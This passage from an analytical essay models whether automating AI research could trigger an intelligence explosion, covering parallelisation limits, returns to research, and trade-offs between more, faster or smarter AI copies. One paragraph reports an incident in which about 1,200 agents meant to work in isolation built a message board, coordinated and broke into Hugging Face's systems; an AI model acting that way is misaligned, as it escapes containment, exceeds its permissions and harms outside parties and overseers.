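Greenblatt's two answers are consistent if λ falls as the team grows. Suppose λ is 0.7 between one researcher and a hundred, and 0.4 between a hundred and a thousand. A hundred researchers are then equivalent to one working at 25 times normal speed, and growing to a thousand multiplies this by 2.5, to about 63. A constant λ of 0.6 would give the same total. So an estimate of 0.6 for the whole range is compatible with an estimate of 0.4 for the latest hires.

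*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason, credited to Trammell, to expect a decline. A fast-growing population of AI researchers could take on the tasks that are easiest to divide first. The remaining tasks would be harder to split up, so each further doubling of the population would add less than the last.

The condition for acceleration then depends on λ at the current size of the AI workforce. If past data give r = 1.4 and human researchers had a λ of 0.6, β is 0.43. Copies alone sustain acceleration as long as λ stays above 0.43. If λ started at 0.6 and fell by 0.05 with every tenfold increase in copies, acceleration would stop after the workforce had grown about 2,700-fold.

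That is less than the likely jump from human to AI staff numbers. If λ declined at this rate from the size of today's laboratories upwards, it would fall to 0.4 by the time the workforce was 10,000 times as large, and a loop based on copies alone would slow down from the start. If the decline were half as fast, λ would be 0.5 at that point and progress would still accelerate, at least for a while. The decline would occur even if AI copies coordinated as well as people do, and nobody knows its rate, so a single measurement of λ, however accurate, isn't enough to determine whether progress would accelerate.

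### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

If λ is constant, even at a low value, enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any period, however short. At λ = 0.4, research would run a million times as fast with 10^15 times as many researchers. That number is absurdly large, but nothing in the formula rules out such a speed-up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also warns that economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

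In its simplest form, Trammell's ceiling changes the production function to

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · min(E, P)^λ

where E is raw research effort and P is the largest amount of effort that parallelisation technology lets developers use at once. One example of this technology is a simulator accurate enough to let engineers test many changes to a factory in parallel. Another is Anthropic's software for teams of AI agents, which allows a single project to make good use of more compute.

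The sharp minimum is a simplification. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a smoother version, in which extra researchers always help a little, but their total contribution approaches a limit that depends on the level of software. This version is more realistic but harder to estimate.

Trammell thinks that P usually grew fast enough in the past for a shortage of researchers to be the tighter limit. If so, min(E, P) was equal to E in the historical data, which therefore contain almost no information about P. That is why an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion.

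The effect of the ceiling depends on how fast it rises with efficiency. Suppose that P grows as A^ψ, while the number of copies grows in proportion to A. If ψ is below 1, the copies eventually outnumber the amount of effort that developers can use. From then on, P sets the pace:

growth rate of A = K · A^(λψ − β)

Progress accelerates if λψ exceeds β, or equivalently if ψ exceeds 1/r. If r is 1.2, ψ must exceed 0.83, so each doubling of efficiency has to increase usable parallel work by more than 78%. If r is 2, ψ only has to exceed 0.5, which means an increase of more than 41% per doubling.

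Trammell's three cases correspond to ranges of ψ. The ordinary condition applies when ψ is at least 1, and the slower explosion occurs when ψ is between 1/r and 1. When ψ equals 1/r, growth stays exponential because usable effort rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. When ψ is below 1/r, growth slows down. In the slower explosion, parallelisation technology must outpace what Trammell calls the "technological frontier", which corresponds here to the effort needed to keep progress steady.

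With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which together give r = 1.2, the outcomes look like this.

| ψ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 93% | 33 |
| 0.9 | 97% | 83 |
| 0.83 | 100% | never |
| 0.7 | 106% | never |
| 0.5 | 115% | never |

The row for ψ = 0.9 technically describes an explosion, but 83 doublings are a 10^25-fold improvement. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten after full automation before it reached its limits. Their units differ from the table's, but not by enough to change the conclusion that software would reach its limits long before progress became ten times as fast. Even without a ceiling, 33 doublings are a 10^10-fold improvement, so a loop with an r this close to 1 accelerates very gently.

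Developers could also try to raise ψ. Trammell notes that improving parallelisation is a research problem and faces the same constraints as any other. Some AI copies could work on better coordination tools, leaving fewer to work on algorithms directly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a better tool raises the ceiling, and there are no estimates of that.

### The one-time jump for AI copies

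Trammell expects the ceiling on parallel research to be much higher for AI researchers than for people. New copies can start with the same weights and context, without years of education or time to settle in, and can share code, experiment logs and machine-readable results. He therefore suggests that switching from human to AI research could produce a large one-time jump in how much work can run in parallel.

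Such a jump raises P without changing ψ, so it only postpones the ceiling. If the ceiling starts at J times the available effort, it binds once efficiency has risen by a factor of J^(1/(1−ψ)). With a J of 1,000, that takes a million-fold improvement if ψ is 0.5 and a 10^15-fold improvement, which is near the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, if ψ is 0.8. A large enough J can therefore make the ceiling irrelevant in practice, although it doesn't affect the long-run condition.

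However, the jump in coordination would have to be large to match the growth in the workforce, which might be about 10,000-fold when AI systems replace human staff. If coordination improved only a hundredfold at the same moment, and human laboratories had already been near the limit of how many researchers could usefully work in parallel, most of the new AI copies would add nothing at first.

Copies of the same AI model also tend to make the same mistakes and favour the same ideas, so they are more likely than human teams to duplicate one another's work. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human ones through fine-tuning and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training. Until then, their similarity offsets some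 of the benefit of easier communication.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 suggests that large groups of AI agents can coordinate without much outside help. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation, set up a makeshift message board, coordinated through it and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that a thousand copies can communicate, but not how much the thousandth copy added.

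### Measuring crowding with AI agents

Researchers can use AI agents to measure λ experimentally by running the same project with ten agents and with a thousand, which nobody can do with human laboratories. Trammell wrote in July 2026 that the effect of parallelisation limits had barely been studied. He proposed giving increasingly large groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period.

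Crowding is hard to separate from the rising difficulty of the problem. A larger group gets further, so it spends more of its time on harder improvements. Suppose the true values are λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and ten agents raise efficiency 2.25-fold in the time allowed. A hundred agents would raise it about 8.9-fold, which is 2.7 times as many doublings. Someone who ignored the extra difficulty would estimate λ at only 0.43.

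Timing each group to the same milestone solves the problem. With E agents working from a starting efficiency of 1, the production function gives

time to reach efficiency A = (A^β − 1) / (β · θ · E^λ)

Two groups that aim for the same A face the same total difficulty, so for given group sizes the ratio of their times depends only on λ. If ten agents need 20 days to double training efficiency and a hundred agents need 8 days, then ten times the agents made research 2.5 times as fast, so λ is about 0.4. The difficulty exponent β can be estimated within one group, since each further doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

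Repeating the test at several group sizes would show whether λ falls with scale. Repeating it with better coordination software, as Trammell also suggests, would show how much the ceiling changes. Each group would need computing power in proportion to its size, or the experiment would measure the effect of a chip shortage rather than of group size.

The problem Trammell has in mind already has a long public history. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the records by how much expertise each improvement required and where the idea came from, and marked those that the official history attributes to AI agents. Some records came from inventions such as Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's parameters during training, and others from simple changes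 such as using a newer version of a software library.

These records could help show how much of the work had to happen in sequence. The paper behind Trammell's article proposes checking whether past improvements are separable, meaning different teams could have found them simultaneously, or depend on one another. The library upgrade looks separable, because anyone could have made it at any time. Another record came from lowering a limit on the model's output scores from 30 to 15, which was possible only after someone had introduced the limit.

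Neither the record history nor METR's classification varies the number of agents, so λ cannot be estimated from either. An experiment that varied the number of agents on the speedrun could make progress look easier than it is, because agents may remember published improvements from their training data. It would also probably overestimate λ for frontier research, because speedrun training runs are short, whereas the largest runs at leading developers can take three months or more.

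Evidence from inside AI companies is even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it was running roughly 30,000 agents at once and had found no sustained doubling in the speed of AI progress. Taken at face value, this suggests severe crowding. If a company with 3,000 researchers had added 30,000 equally good ones and progress had still not doubled in speed, λ would be below 0.29.

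But the agents are not as good as human researchers. If each were worth a hundredth of a researcher, 30,000 of them would enlarge that company's workforce by only a tenth, and progress would not double in speed even if λ were 1. METR (2026) explains in a separate analysis that working out how much progress AI labour has caused also requires estimating the contributions of human researchers and growing training compute. Any acceleration in 2026 might not yet be visible, because the effect on capabilities appears only once a model is finished.

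## Efficiency spent on more copies

If the feedback loop depends on running more copies, the condition r > 1 applies to runtime efficiency, because the same chips can run more copies only if each copy needs less compute. Most published values of r for AI are for training efficiency instead, and reducing the compute needed to train a model doesn't reduce the compute needed to run it by the same factor.

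### What the published estimates measure

The best data come from the chess program Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues took 255 readings of its playing strength and converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have raised its strength by the same amount. On this scale, about 99 points of Elo, the standard rating for chess players, equal one doubling of efficiency. The researchers measured research effort by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day on proposed changes.

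The fit gives an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A version that plays equally well in half the time can play twice as many games on the same chips, so this r measures runtime efficiency and the threshold is 1. The estimate is little more than one standard error below that threshold, so it doesn't rule out acceleration. The fit also gives a λ of 0.39, well below the 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden use. But that λ describes the value of extra tests, which are more like extra experiments than extra researchers.

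Stockfish also shows that a simple ratio of growth rates can be misleading. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which would give an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The ratio works when growth is steady, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress. They started from a broad range of possible values for r, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and updated it using that rate. They measured research effort by counting the authors who had published on the subject.

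| Field | Kind of efficiency | Doubling time of efficiency | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Training | 9 months (2012–2022) | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Sample | 11 months (2015–2019) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Runtime | 2 years (1997–2018) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Runtime | 6.3 years (1998–2018) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

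SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits. The value for SAT solvers is the highest in the table but also one of the least reliable. The rate of progress used to calculate it comes from another paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues translated this into the two-year doubling of Moore's law. Research effort was measured by the number of authors, which grew by only about 8% a year, so r would halve if effort had actually grown by 16%.

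Sample efficiency is the inverse of the amount of experience a system needs to learn a task. A system that learns a game from half as many rounds takes just as much compute to run afterwards, so the 1.58 for reinforcement learning is very weak evidence of how many more copies could be run.

Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish because its data are the best, even though the medians for the other four fields all exceed 1. That is statistically reasonable, but Stockfish, SAT solvers and linear programming work very differently from a language model. The two estimates from machine learning measure training compute and experience.

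*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives two later estimates of r for language models, both for training efficiency. The first uses the number of published papers to measure research effort, and its median and entire 90% interval are above 1. The second uses OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Training efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year and the combined research inputs at about 1.15, which gives an r of 0.96.

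Both estimates, like the author counts, leave out ideas from neighbouring fields. Research inputs probably grew more slowly outside the leading laboratories than inside them, so including the outside inputs would raise r.

A continuous rate of 1.1 means that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold each year. Anson Ho, in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, estimates a fall closer to tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. With the same research inputs, tenfold progress would raise r from 0.96 to 2.0, and Ho's interval would give values from 0.6 to 3.4. He also suspects that part of the measured gain came from larger training runs, in which case r overstates what the researchers achieved.

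### From training gains to copies

Training a model takes roughly its compute per token (a word or piece of a word) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. Running the finished model takes roughly the same compute per token, apart from a constant factor. A gain in training efficiency therefore lets more copies run only to the extent that it lowers compute per token, usually because the model is smaller.

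The Chinchilla scaling rule, named after a DeepMind language model, describes how to divide a training budget between model size and training text. Davidson and Houlden summarise it as about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 200 billion tokens. If a better algorithm cuts the compute needed for the same performance to a quarter, the new training run could take any of the following forms.

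| What the improvement reduces | Parameters | Training tokens | Copies on the same chips | n | An r of 1.4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the old model) | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1 | | |
| Parameters and tokens equally | 5 billion | 100 billion | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Parameters only | 2.5 billion | 200 billion | 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Tokens only | 10 billion | 50 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Davidson and Houlden conclude from the Chinchilla rule that a fourfold gain in training efficiency raises runtime efficiency between twofold and fourfold. These bounds correspond to the second and third rows of the table, where n is 0.5 and 1. If the improved algorithm still follows the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the parameter count and the number of training tokens must both halve to cut their product to a quarter, and the model needs half as much compute to run. If the improvement makes each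 parameter more useful and the model still trains on all 200 billion tokens, the parameter count falls to a quarter, and so does the compute needed to run the model. An architecture that uses only a quarter of its parameters for each token would have the same effect on runtime compute.

Computer vision's r of 1.4 therefore becomes 0.7 to 1.4 when the unit is copies. Davidson and Houlden choose about 1, the geometric mean of this range. That estimate does not include the uncertainty in the 1.4. Multiplying the low end of its 90% interval by the smallest n and the high end by the largest n gives a range of 0.4 to 2.4.

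The case in the last row lies outside their range, and it may be common. If better data teach the model four times as much per token, training takes less compute but the model stays the same size. Ho thinks that better data, such as carefully filtered or synthetic text, account for most of the software progress in language models. He and his co-authors also tried to split past gains into the two kinds, and found that most came from needing fewer tokens. But he calls this weak evidence, because small changes to the method sometimes reversed the result.

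If Ho is right about data, n for training gains could be below 0.5, which would reduce an r of 1.4 to less than 0.7 when the gains are spent on copies. A developer could avoid some of this loss by training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The rule minimises training compute, but a company that plans to run millions of copies cares about the total compute for training and running them. Better data would free up compute for the extra training. How far this raises n depends on how small a model can get before more text stops compensating for its size.

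### Runtime gains that need no training gain

Ryan Greenblatt thinks researchers can usually cut the cost of running an existing capability by a given factor more easily than they can improve the frontier by the same factor. In his central guess, the effort that would double the efficiency of frontier training could instead cut running costs by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. He finds exponents from 0.5 to 2 plausible and says he is quite confused about the right value. The low end, 0.5, corresponds to the equal split in the Chinchilla rule.

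With an exponent n of 1.25, a training r of 1.4 becomes 1.75 in copies, and values of n from 0.5 to 2 give 0.7 to 2.8. Greenblatt's n can exceed 1 because he estimates how far researchers could reduce the compute needed to run a model if they worked on that directly. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far it falls as a by-product of better training. Greenblatt's version suits a loop in which the developer uses all its efficiency gains to run more copies, although his number is a judgement and nobody has measured it.

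Researchers who work on running costs have several techniques that do little or nothing for frontier training:

- Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one.
- Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer digits, and pruning removes some of them altogether.
- Caching saves earlier results, which helps most when an agent reads the same material many times.
- Routing sends easy tasks to a smaller model.

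Davidson and Houlden raise their estimate of r from about 1 to a range of 1 to 2 because of such techniques. They think r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even if efficiency gains are the only gains. They don't calculate the increase, and the upper end would be hard to reach. To raise r from 1 to 2, these techniques would have to add as many doublings of runtime efficiency as better training does, and keep adding them as research effort grows.

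It is hard for any single technique to keep producing efficiency gains. Reducing parameters from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory they need by a factor of four, and even going down to one bit would cut it only sixteenfold, or four doublings. If routing sends 80% of the work to a model that costs a tenth as much, the total cost falls 3.6-fold, but it can't fall more than fivefold while the other 20% still needs the large model. Once these gains are used up, efficiency stops improving unless researchers keep inventing new techniques.

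Distillation is less limited, because each better frontier model can teach a new small one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not exist. Comparing the apparent 33-fold gain in training efficiency with the gain of only about 1.7-fold in running efficiency would give an n of about 0.15, which is misleadingly low as a guide to the loop.

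The example is better read as showing that a company that already had BERT could run 1.7 times as many copies after a small extra training run. Ho notes that distillation doesn't let a developer reach higher capabilities at the frontier. This doesn't matter in a loop based on copies alone, since the copies never get smarter. But it also means there is never a better teacher to distill from, so the gains from distillation would eventually run out too.

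### What falling prices can show

If n is the number of times runtime efficiency doubles when training efficiency doubles, one could estimate it by comparing their doubling times. Eth and Davidson's March 2025 report for Forethought gives doubling times for language models of about 8 months for training efficiency and 4 months for runtime efficiency, so n would be about 2, above both ends of the Chinchilla range.

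Eth and Davidson trust neither figure fully. The training estimate is probably too slow, because it leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run. The runtime estimate is probably too fast, because it is based on falling costs, which also reflect better hardware and competition between sellers. They therefore assume about 6 months for both, which implies an n of 1.

Ho's newer estimate of training progress changes the answer again. The next table keeps the runtime doubling time at 4 months in every row except the one for Eth and Davidson's compromise.

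| Training progress | Training doubling time | Runtime doubling time | Implied n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's low end, 2× a year | 12 months | 4 months | 3 |
| Eth and Davidson's data | 8 months | 4 months | 2 |
| Eth and Davidson's compromise | 6 months | 6 months | 1 |
| Ho's central guess, 10× a year | 3.6 months | 4 months | 0.9 |
| Ho's high end, 50× a year | 2.1 months | 4 months | 0.5 |

These figures are compatible with any n between 0.5 and 3. In every row that uses the 4-month figure, hardware and competition would have to account for some of the fall in cost. The comparison makes a very low n less plausible, because the cost of running a given capability would not have fallen so fast if nearly all training gains came from better data and developers could not turn them into smaller models.

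Choosing which capability's cost to track adds another bias to price data. In *State of play of AI progress*, an Interconnects newsletter article, the researcher Nathan Lambert attributes falling prices on particular evaluations partly to more efficient training and partly to laboratories getting better at the specific abilities those evaluations test. A small model trained intensively on competition mathematics may match an older, larger model on a mathematics test but not as an AI researcher. The cost of the test score would then fall faster than the cost of a useful copy, and n would look too high.

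The cost of research can also fall by less than the price of a token. If a cheaper model needs three times as many tokens to solve the same problem, a sixfold fall in the price per token only doubles the number of useful copies. A better measure for the loop would therefore be the compute needed to complete whole research tasks.

Even accurate costs would reflect a growing supply of chips, whereas the loop has to run on a fixed one. Greenblatt observes that developers have made models cheaper to run partly by using more compute to train small models for longer. Part of the fall in cost therefore came from additional chips, even where it looks like better software. With a fixed stock of chips, training a small model for longer takes compute away from the AI researchers already at work.

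## Efficiency spent on faster copies

A developer can use efficiency gains to run fewer, faster copies of a model instead of more copies. When λ is below 1, doubling one researcher's speed doubles the pace of research, while adding a second researcher at normal speed multiplies it by only 2^λ, or 1.62 at λ = 0.7.

The same trade works on a fixed stock of chips. If the chips produce T tokens a second in total and each copy uses s of them, T/s copies can run at once. Copies have exponent λ and speed has exponent 1, so the contribution of the AI workforce to research is

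labour output = (T/s)^λ · s = T^λ · s^(1−λ)

If T stays the same, doubling the speed halves the number of copies but still raises labour output by a factor of 2^(1−λ), a gain of 23% at λ = 0.7, 37% at 0.55 and 52% at 0.4. With T fixed, output would therefore be highest with a single copy running at enormous speed, but in practice T falls as s rises, and a given model has a maximum speed no matter how many chips it runs on.

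### Greenblatt's formula

Ryan Greenblatt uses this relation with λ = 0.7 and adds a factor for how much each token achieves:

labour output = (cost reduction)^0.7 × (speed gain)^0.3 × (productivity per token)

Halving the compute needed per token doubles T, which has exponent λ. Productivity has exponent 1 because a copy that gets twice as much done per token is in effect twice as fast, without using more tokens. The exponent on speed is only 0.3 because a faster copy uses more tokens per second, which leaves fewer for other copies.

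Greenblatt then leaves productivity unchanged and asks what a doubling of training efficiency does to the other two factors. His guess for running costs is the 2^1.25 reduction already described. For speed, he reasons that a model's depth and width tend to grow together, so the number of parameters rises roughly as the cube of the number of layers. A cheaper, smaller model therefore has fewer layers to work through, and its speed rises by at least the cube root of the cost reduction. That is 2^0.42, or about a third faster. The exponents add up to

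1.25 × 0.7 + (1.25/3) × 0.3 = 0.875 + 0.125 = 1.0

Each doubling of training efficiency would thus double labour output, an exponent of 1. Greenblatt calls the round number a coincidence, and thinks the exponent might reach 1.1 if some of the research went directly into speed and productivity.

This exponent of 1.0 measures a speed-up in research, equivalent to 1.43 doublings of copies at λ = 0.7. It has different units from r, so it does not correspond to the borderline case r = 1. It corresponds to λn + v + q in the general condition, with v = 0.42 and n = 0.83 (n is below 1.25 because each copy now uses more tokens). The required r is therefore 0.7/1.0, or 0.7.

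Repeating the sum with lower values of λ gives the following, with r measured on training efficiency.

| λ | From cheaper tokens | From faster copies | Total exponent | Required r | Required r if speed did not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.875 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

A lower λ shrinks the total, because most of the gain still comes as extra tokens for parallel work. The required r still falls, because the table holds r fixed and lets β fall with λ. If β were held fixed instead, the smaller total would make acceleration less likely at λ = 0.4 than at 0.7.

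### What limits the speed of one copy

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, the chips must work through the model's layers in order. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates a rough speed limit from this, assuming about 100 layers with two matrix multiplications each, and about 100 microseconds per multiplication to use the chip well. One pass then takes 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 tokens a second.

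More chips can share the work inside a layer, but they have to exchange results before the next layer starts. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off. Adding chips shortens the time spent on arithmetic and on reading parameters from memory but lengthens the exchanges, so beyond some number of chips the language model runs slower. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, the estimated maximum is 189 tokens a second on 24 of Nvidia's H100 chips, regardless of cost. Doubling the speed of the chips' memory would cut the time per token by at most about 20%.

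Delay is also the tighter limit in other estimates. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a similar model to benchmark runs and found a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per pass, which would allow at most 200 passes a second.

Cost rises well before a model reaches its maximum speed. The chips must read the model's parameters from memory on every pass, so operators process requests in batches that share each reading. Smaller batches give each user faster responses but spread the cost over fewer users. *InferenceX Articles* (2026), from SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI chips, gives a configuration in which a tenfold increase in speed for each user, from about 25 to 260 tokens a second, cuts each chip's output to a thirtieth, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second.

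Smaller models ease several of these limits at once because they have fewer parameters to read and usually fewer layers. Depth matters more than width. In Erdil's approximation, the minimum time per token grows in proportion to the number of layers, but only as the two-thirds power of their width. Running two parts of each layer in parallel, as Google's PaLM did, can also halve the number of exchanges between chips.

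Speculative decoding lets a large model produce several tokens in one pass. A small model drafts the next few tokens, then the large model checks them all at once and discards everything from the first mistake on. Erdil calculates that this raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second and its cost per token by only 12%. But if the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 80%, his formula gives at most five tokens per pass on average, no matter how many the small model drafts. Raising that limit would require a small model that predicts the large one better.

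Special hardware can also run models faster. Groq and Cerebras build chips that hold the model in very fast on-chip memory, and Erdil found Groq two to three times as fast as the best providers using Nvidia chips. A developer running the loop on a fixed stock of chips can't count on this speedup, because it would require buying new hardware.

Software can recover some of the same advantage. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program that runs the whole model on Nvidia chips as one continuous process instead of launching thousands of small ones. TileRT reached 494 tokens a second on GLM-5, a large Chinese model, compared with 136 for the best conventional software at the same numerical precision. The older limit was 50 tokens a second. However, an eight-chip server running TileRT handled only one request at a time.

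The fastest systems are not usually the most capable, so some of the speed on offer comes with lower quality. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that a new coding model produced 1,000 tokens a second, but OpenAI's *Speed* describes GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, its fast coding model, as less capable than its main models. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists only 84 tokens a second for the fast version of OpenAI's flagship.

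Research agents also run tests, search files and wait for experiments, and none of this takes less time when the model writes tokens faster. The model also takes time to produce its first token, and an agent that makes hundreds of short tool calls waits for it every time. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the faster service produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens a second, but the benefit is not focused on this wait.

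### What speed costs in 2026

The price of a faster serving mode reflects the trade-off between copies and speed. Anthropic's fast mode runs the same model with a different configuration. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains it as the ordinary trade-off between batch size and speed, though some users had guessed that it needed new hardware.

If a fast token costs twice as much and a copy uses 2.5 times as many tokens a second, the copy costs five times as much to run. A developer would therefore need a fivefold efficiency gain to make all its copies 2.5 times as fast without reducing their number, which is 0.57 doublings of speed per doubling of efficiency. Spending the same gain on more copies would multiply research output by 5^λ. Speed is the better use of the gain if λ is less than the number of speed doublings per efficiency doubling, which is 0.57 in this example.

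| Case | Speed gain | Cost per token | Cost per running copy | Speed doublings per efficiency doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode, at launch | 2.5× | 6× | 15× | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 fast mode | 2.5× | 2× | 5× | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 1.5× | 2× | 3× | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 1.5× | 2.5× | 3.75× | 0.31 |
| SemiAnalysis, 25 to 260 tokens a second | 10× | 30× | 300× | 0.41 |
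| SemiAnalysis, conventional software to TileRT | 2.2× | 1.5× | 3.3× | 0.66 |

The launch price of Opus 4.6's fast mode comes from Willison, the comparison with Opus 4.8's standard price from *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, and the rates for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, from OpenAI. The last column is calculated from the others.

At λ = 0.7, none of these options beats running more copies. At 0.55, the Opus 4.8 mode is about break-even and TileRT is worthwhile. At 0.4, going from 25 to 260 tokens a second on the measured curve is roughly break-even too. Whether faster copies are worthwhile therefore depends heavily on λ, which nobody has measured well.

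Prices are an imperfect guide to costs. The premium for fast tokens on Opus fell from sixfold to twofold within months, which could reflect better software, a smaller profit margin or both. SemiAnalysis notes that fast modes may earn higher margins, in which case the true cost of speed is lower than the first four rows suggest. The TileRT row is no more reliable, because it mixes two generations of chips. The cost of extra speed also climbs as a model approaches its maximum speed, so an average over a large jump overstates the cost of the first steps.

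Running an agent faster can also save money on things other than tokens. Patel and colleagues argue that fast mode can be much cheaper overall in some situations, such as when an agent uses a rack of chips worth $3.3 million. A slow agent would leave the rack idle while it generates its reasoning.

### Speed gains that repeat

Moving to smaller batches is a one-time choice. A developer would keep trading copies for speed until doing so no longer raised labour output. Output would then be higher at every later date, but this one-time gain only raises the constant K and leaves the required r unchanged.

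The same is true of most of AI researchers' initial speed advantage over people. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that AI copies would work at about 50 times human speed at the point of full automation. It multiplies factors of 3 for working around the clock, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for varying the compute each copy uses and sometimes switching to a faster model that uses less compute. The product is 60, which it rounds down to 50. A copy that already works 24 hours a day cannot gain another factor of 3 by working longer.

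Lasting gains come mainly from serving a given capability with a smaller model. There is better evidence for how much faster the smaller model runs than for most numbers in this debate. Erdil derives a rule of thumb that speed rises with the square root of the reduction in parameters, which gives larger speedups than Greenblatt's cube root. The rule fits measurements of PaLM well. For versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, the shortest times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. The largest version was 68 times the size of the smallest and took 8 times as long.

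Storing parameters with fewer digits gives a smaller speedup. In Erdil's model, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the cost of running Llama 3 70B to a third and makes it 1.47 times as fast, close to the cube root of the threefold saving. Some savings, such as routing easy tasks to a smaller model, don't speed up the copies that still use the large one.

Redwood Research gives a lower figure. For every tenfold gain in effective compute, it suggests three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and the rest as quality. Total token output then rises 3.75-fold, so each doubling of tokens comes with only 0.17 doublings of speed. The essay puts much of the gain into intelligence, and it presents this split as speculative and says it may not be the best one.

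Improvements aimed at speed alone could raise these figures for a while. TileRT is up to twice as fast as conventional software at the same cost per token. But its speedup comes from removing the overhead of launching many small programs, which can only be removed once. Like speculative decoding, it is better counted as a one-time jump than as a steady addition to v.

### When speed lowers the required r, and when it stops

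Suppose that each doubling of runtime efficiency doubles the total number of tokens and raises the speed of each copy by 2^v. The number of copies then rises by 2^(1−v), and the general condition becomes

required r = λ / (λ + (1 − λ) · v)

This uses an r measured on runtime efficiency, and assumes that AI copies crowd one another as much as human researchers did.

| Speed doublings per token doubling (v) | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.55 | λ = 0.4 |
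|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheaper tokens only) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.17 (Redwood Research) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.33 (Greenblatt) | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 (Erdil) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Speed reduces the r needed for self-acceleration most when λ is low, and modestly otherwise. Stockfish's r of 0.83 is too low if all gains become copies, but at λ = 0.4 it would be enough with even the smallest of these speed gains. At λ = 0.7 it would barely be enough even with the largest. If λ is close to 1, speed makes almost no difference because more copies are nearly as good as faster ones.

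These figures also hold only if a copy spends all its time writing tokens. If it spends a share w of its time waiting for tools, a small percentage gain in writing speed raises its overall speed by only 1 − w times that percentage, and w grows as the writing gets faster. For a copy that initially waits 20% of the time, with λ = 0.55 and v = 0.5, the required r is 0.75 instead of 0.71. Once the model writes four times as fast, the copy waits half the time and the required r is 0.83. At 16 times the original speed, it waits 80% of the time and the required r is 0.92.

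At v = 0.5, a 16-fold speed-up takes eight doublings of efficiency, or a 256-fold improvement, which is far less than Davidson and Houlden's lowest estimate of how much software can still improve. AI researchers could delay the slowdown by rewriting their tools to run faster, but experiments on a fixed stock of chips are harder to speed up. Unless the time spent waiting for tools and experiments falls along with the time spent thinking, faster copies help most early in the loop, and the required r then moves back towards 1.

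## Efficiency spent on smarter models

A developer can also use a better training algorithm to train a smarter model. If the algorithm is twice as efficient, using the full training budget produces a model as good as one that would have needed twice the compute under the old algorithm. This doubles the developer's effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by training efficiency.

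If the developer still follows the Chinchilla rule, the new model has as many parameters as the old one and trains on as much text, because the training budget hasn't changed. It needs the same compute to run, so the developer can run the same number of copies at the same speed, and the whole gain is in quality. Shrinking the model instead would have let the developer run about 1.4 times as many copies at the old quality.

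### Counting quality in copies

Copy-equivalents measure a gain in model quality by how much it speeds up research, in the same unit as a gain in the number of copies. A forecaster can't tell from a ten-point gain on a mathematics exam how much sooner the next algorithm will arrive.

The conversion depends heavily on λ, as the following numbers show.

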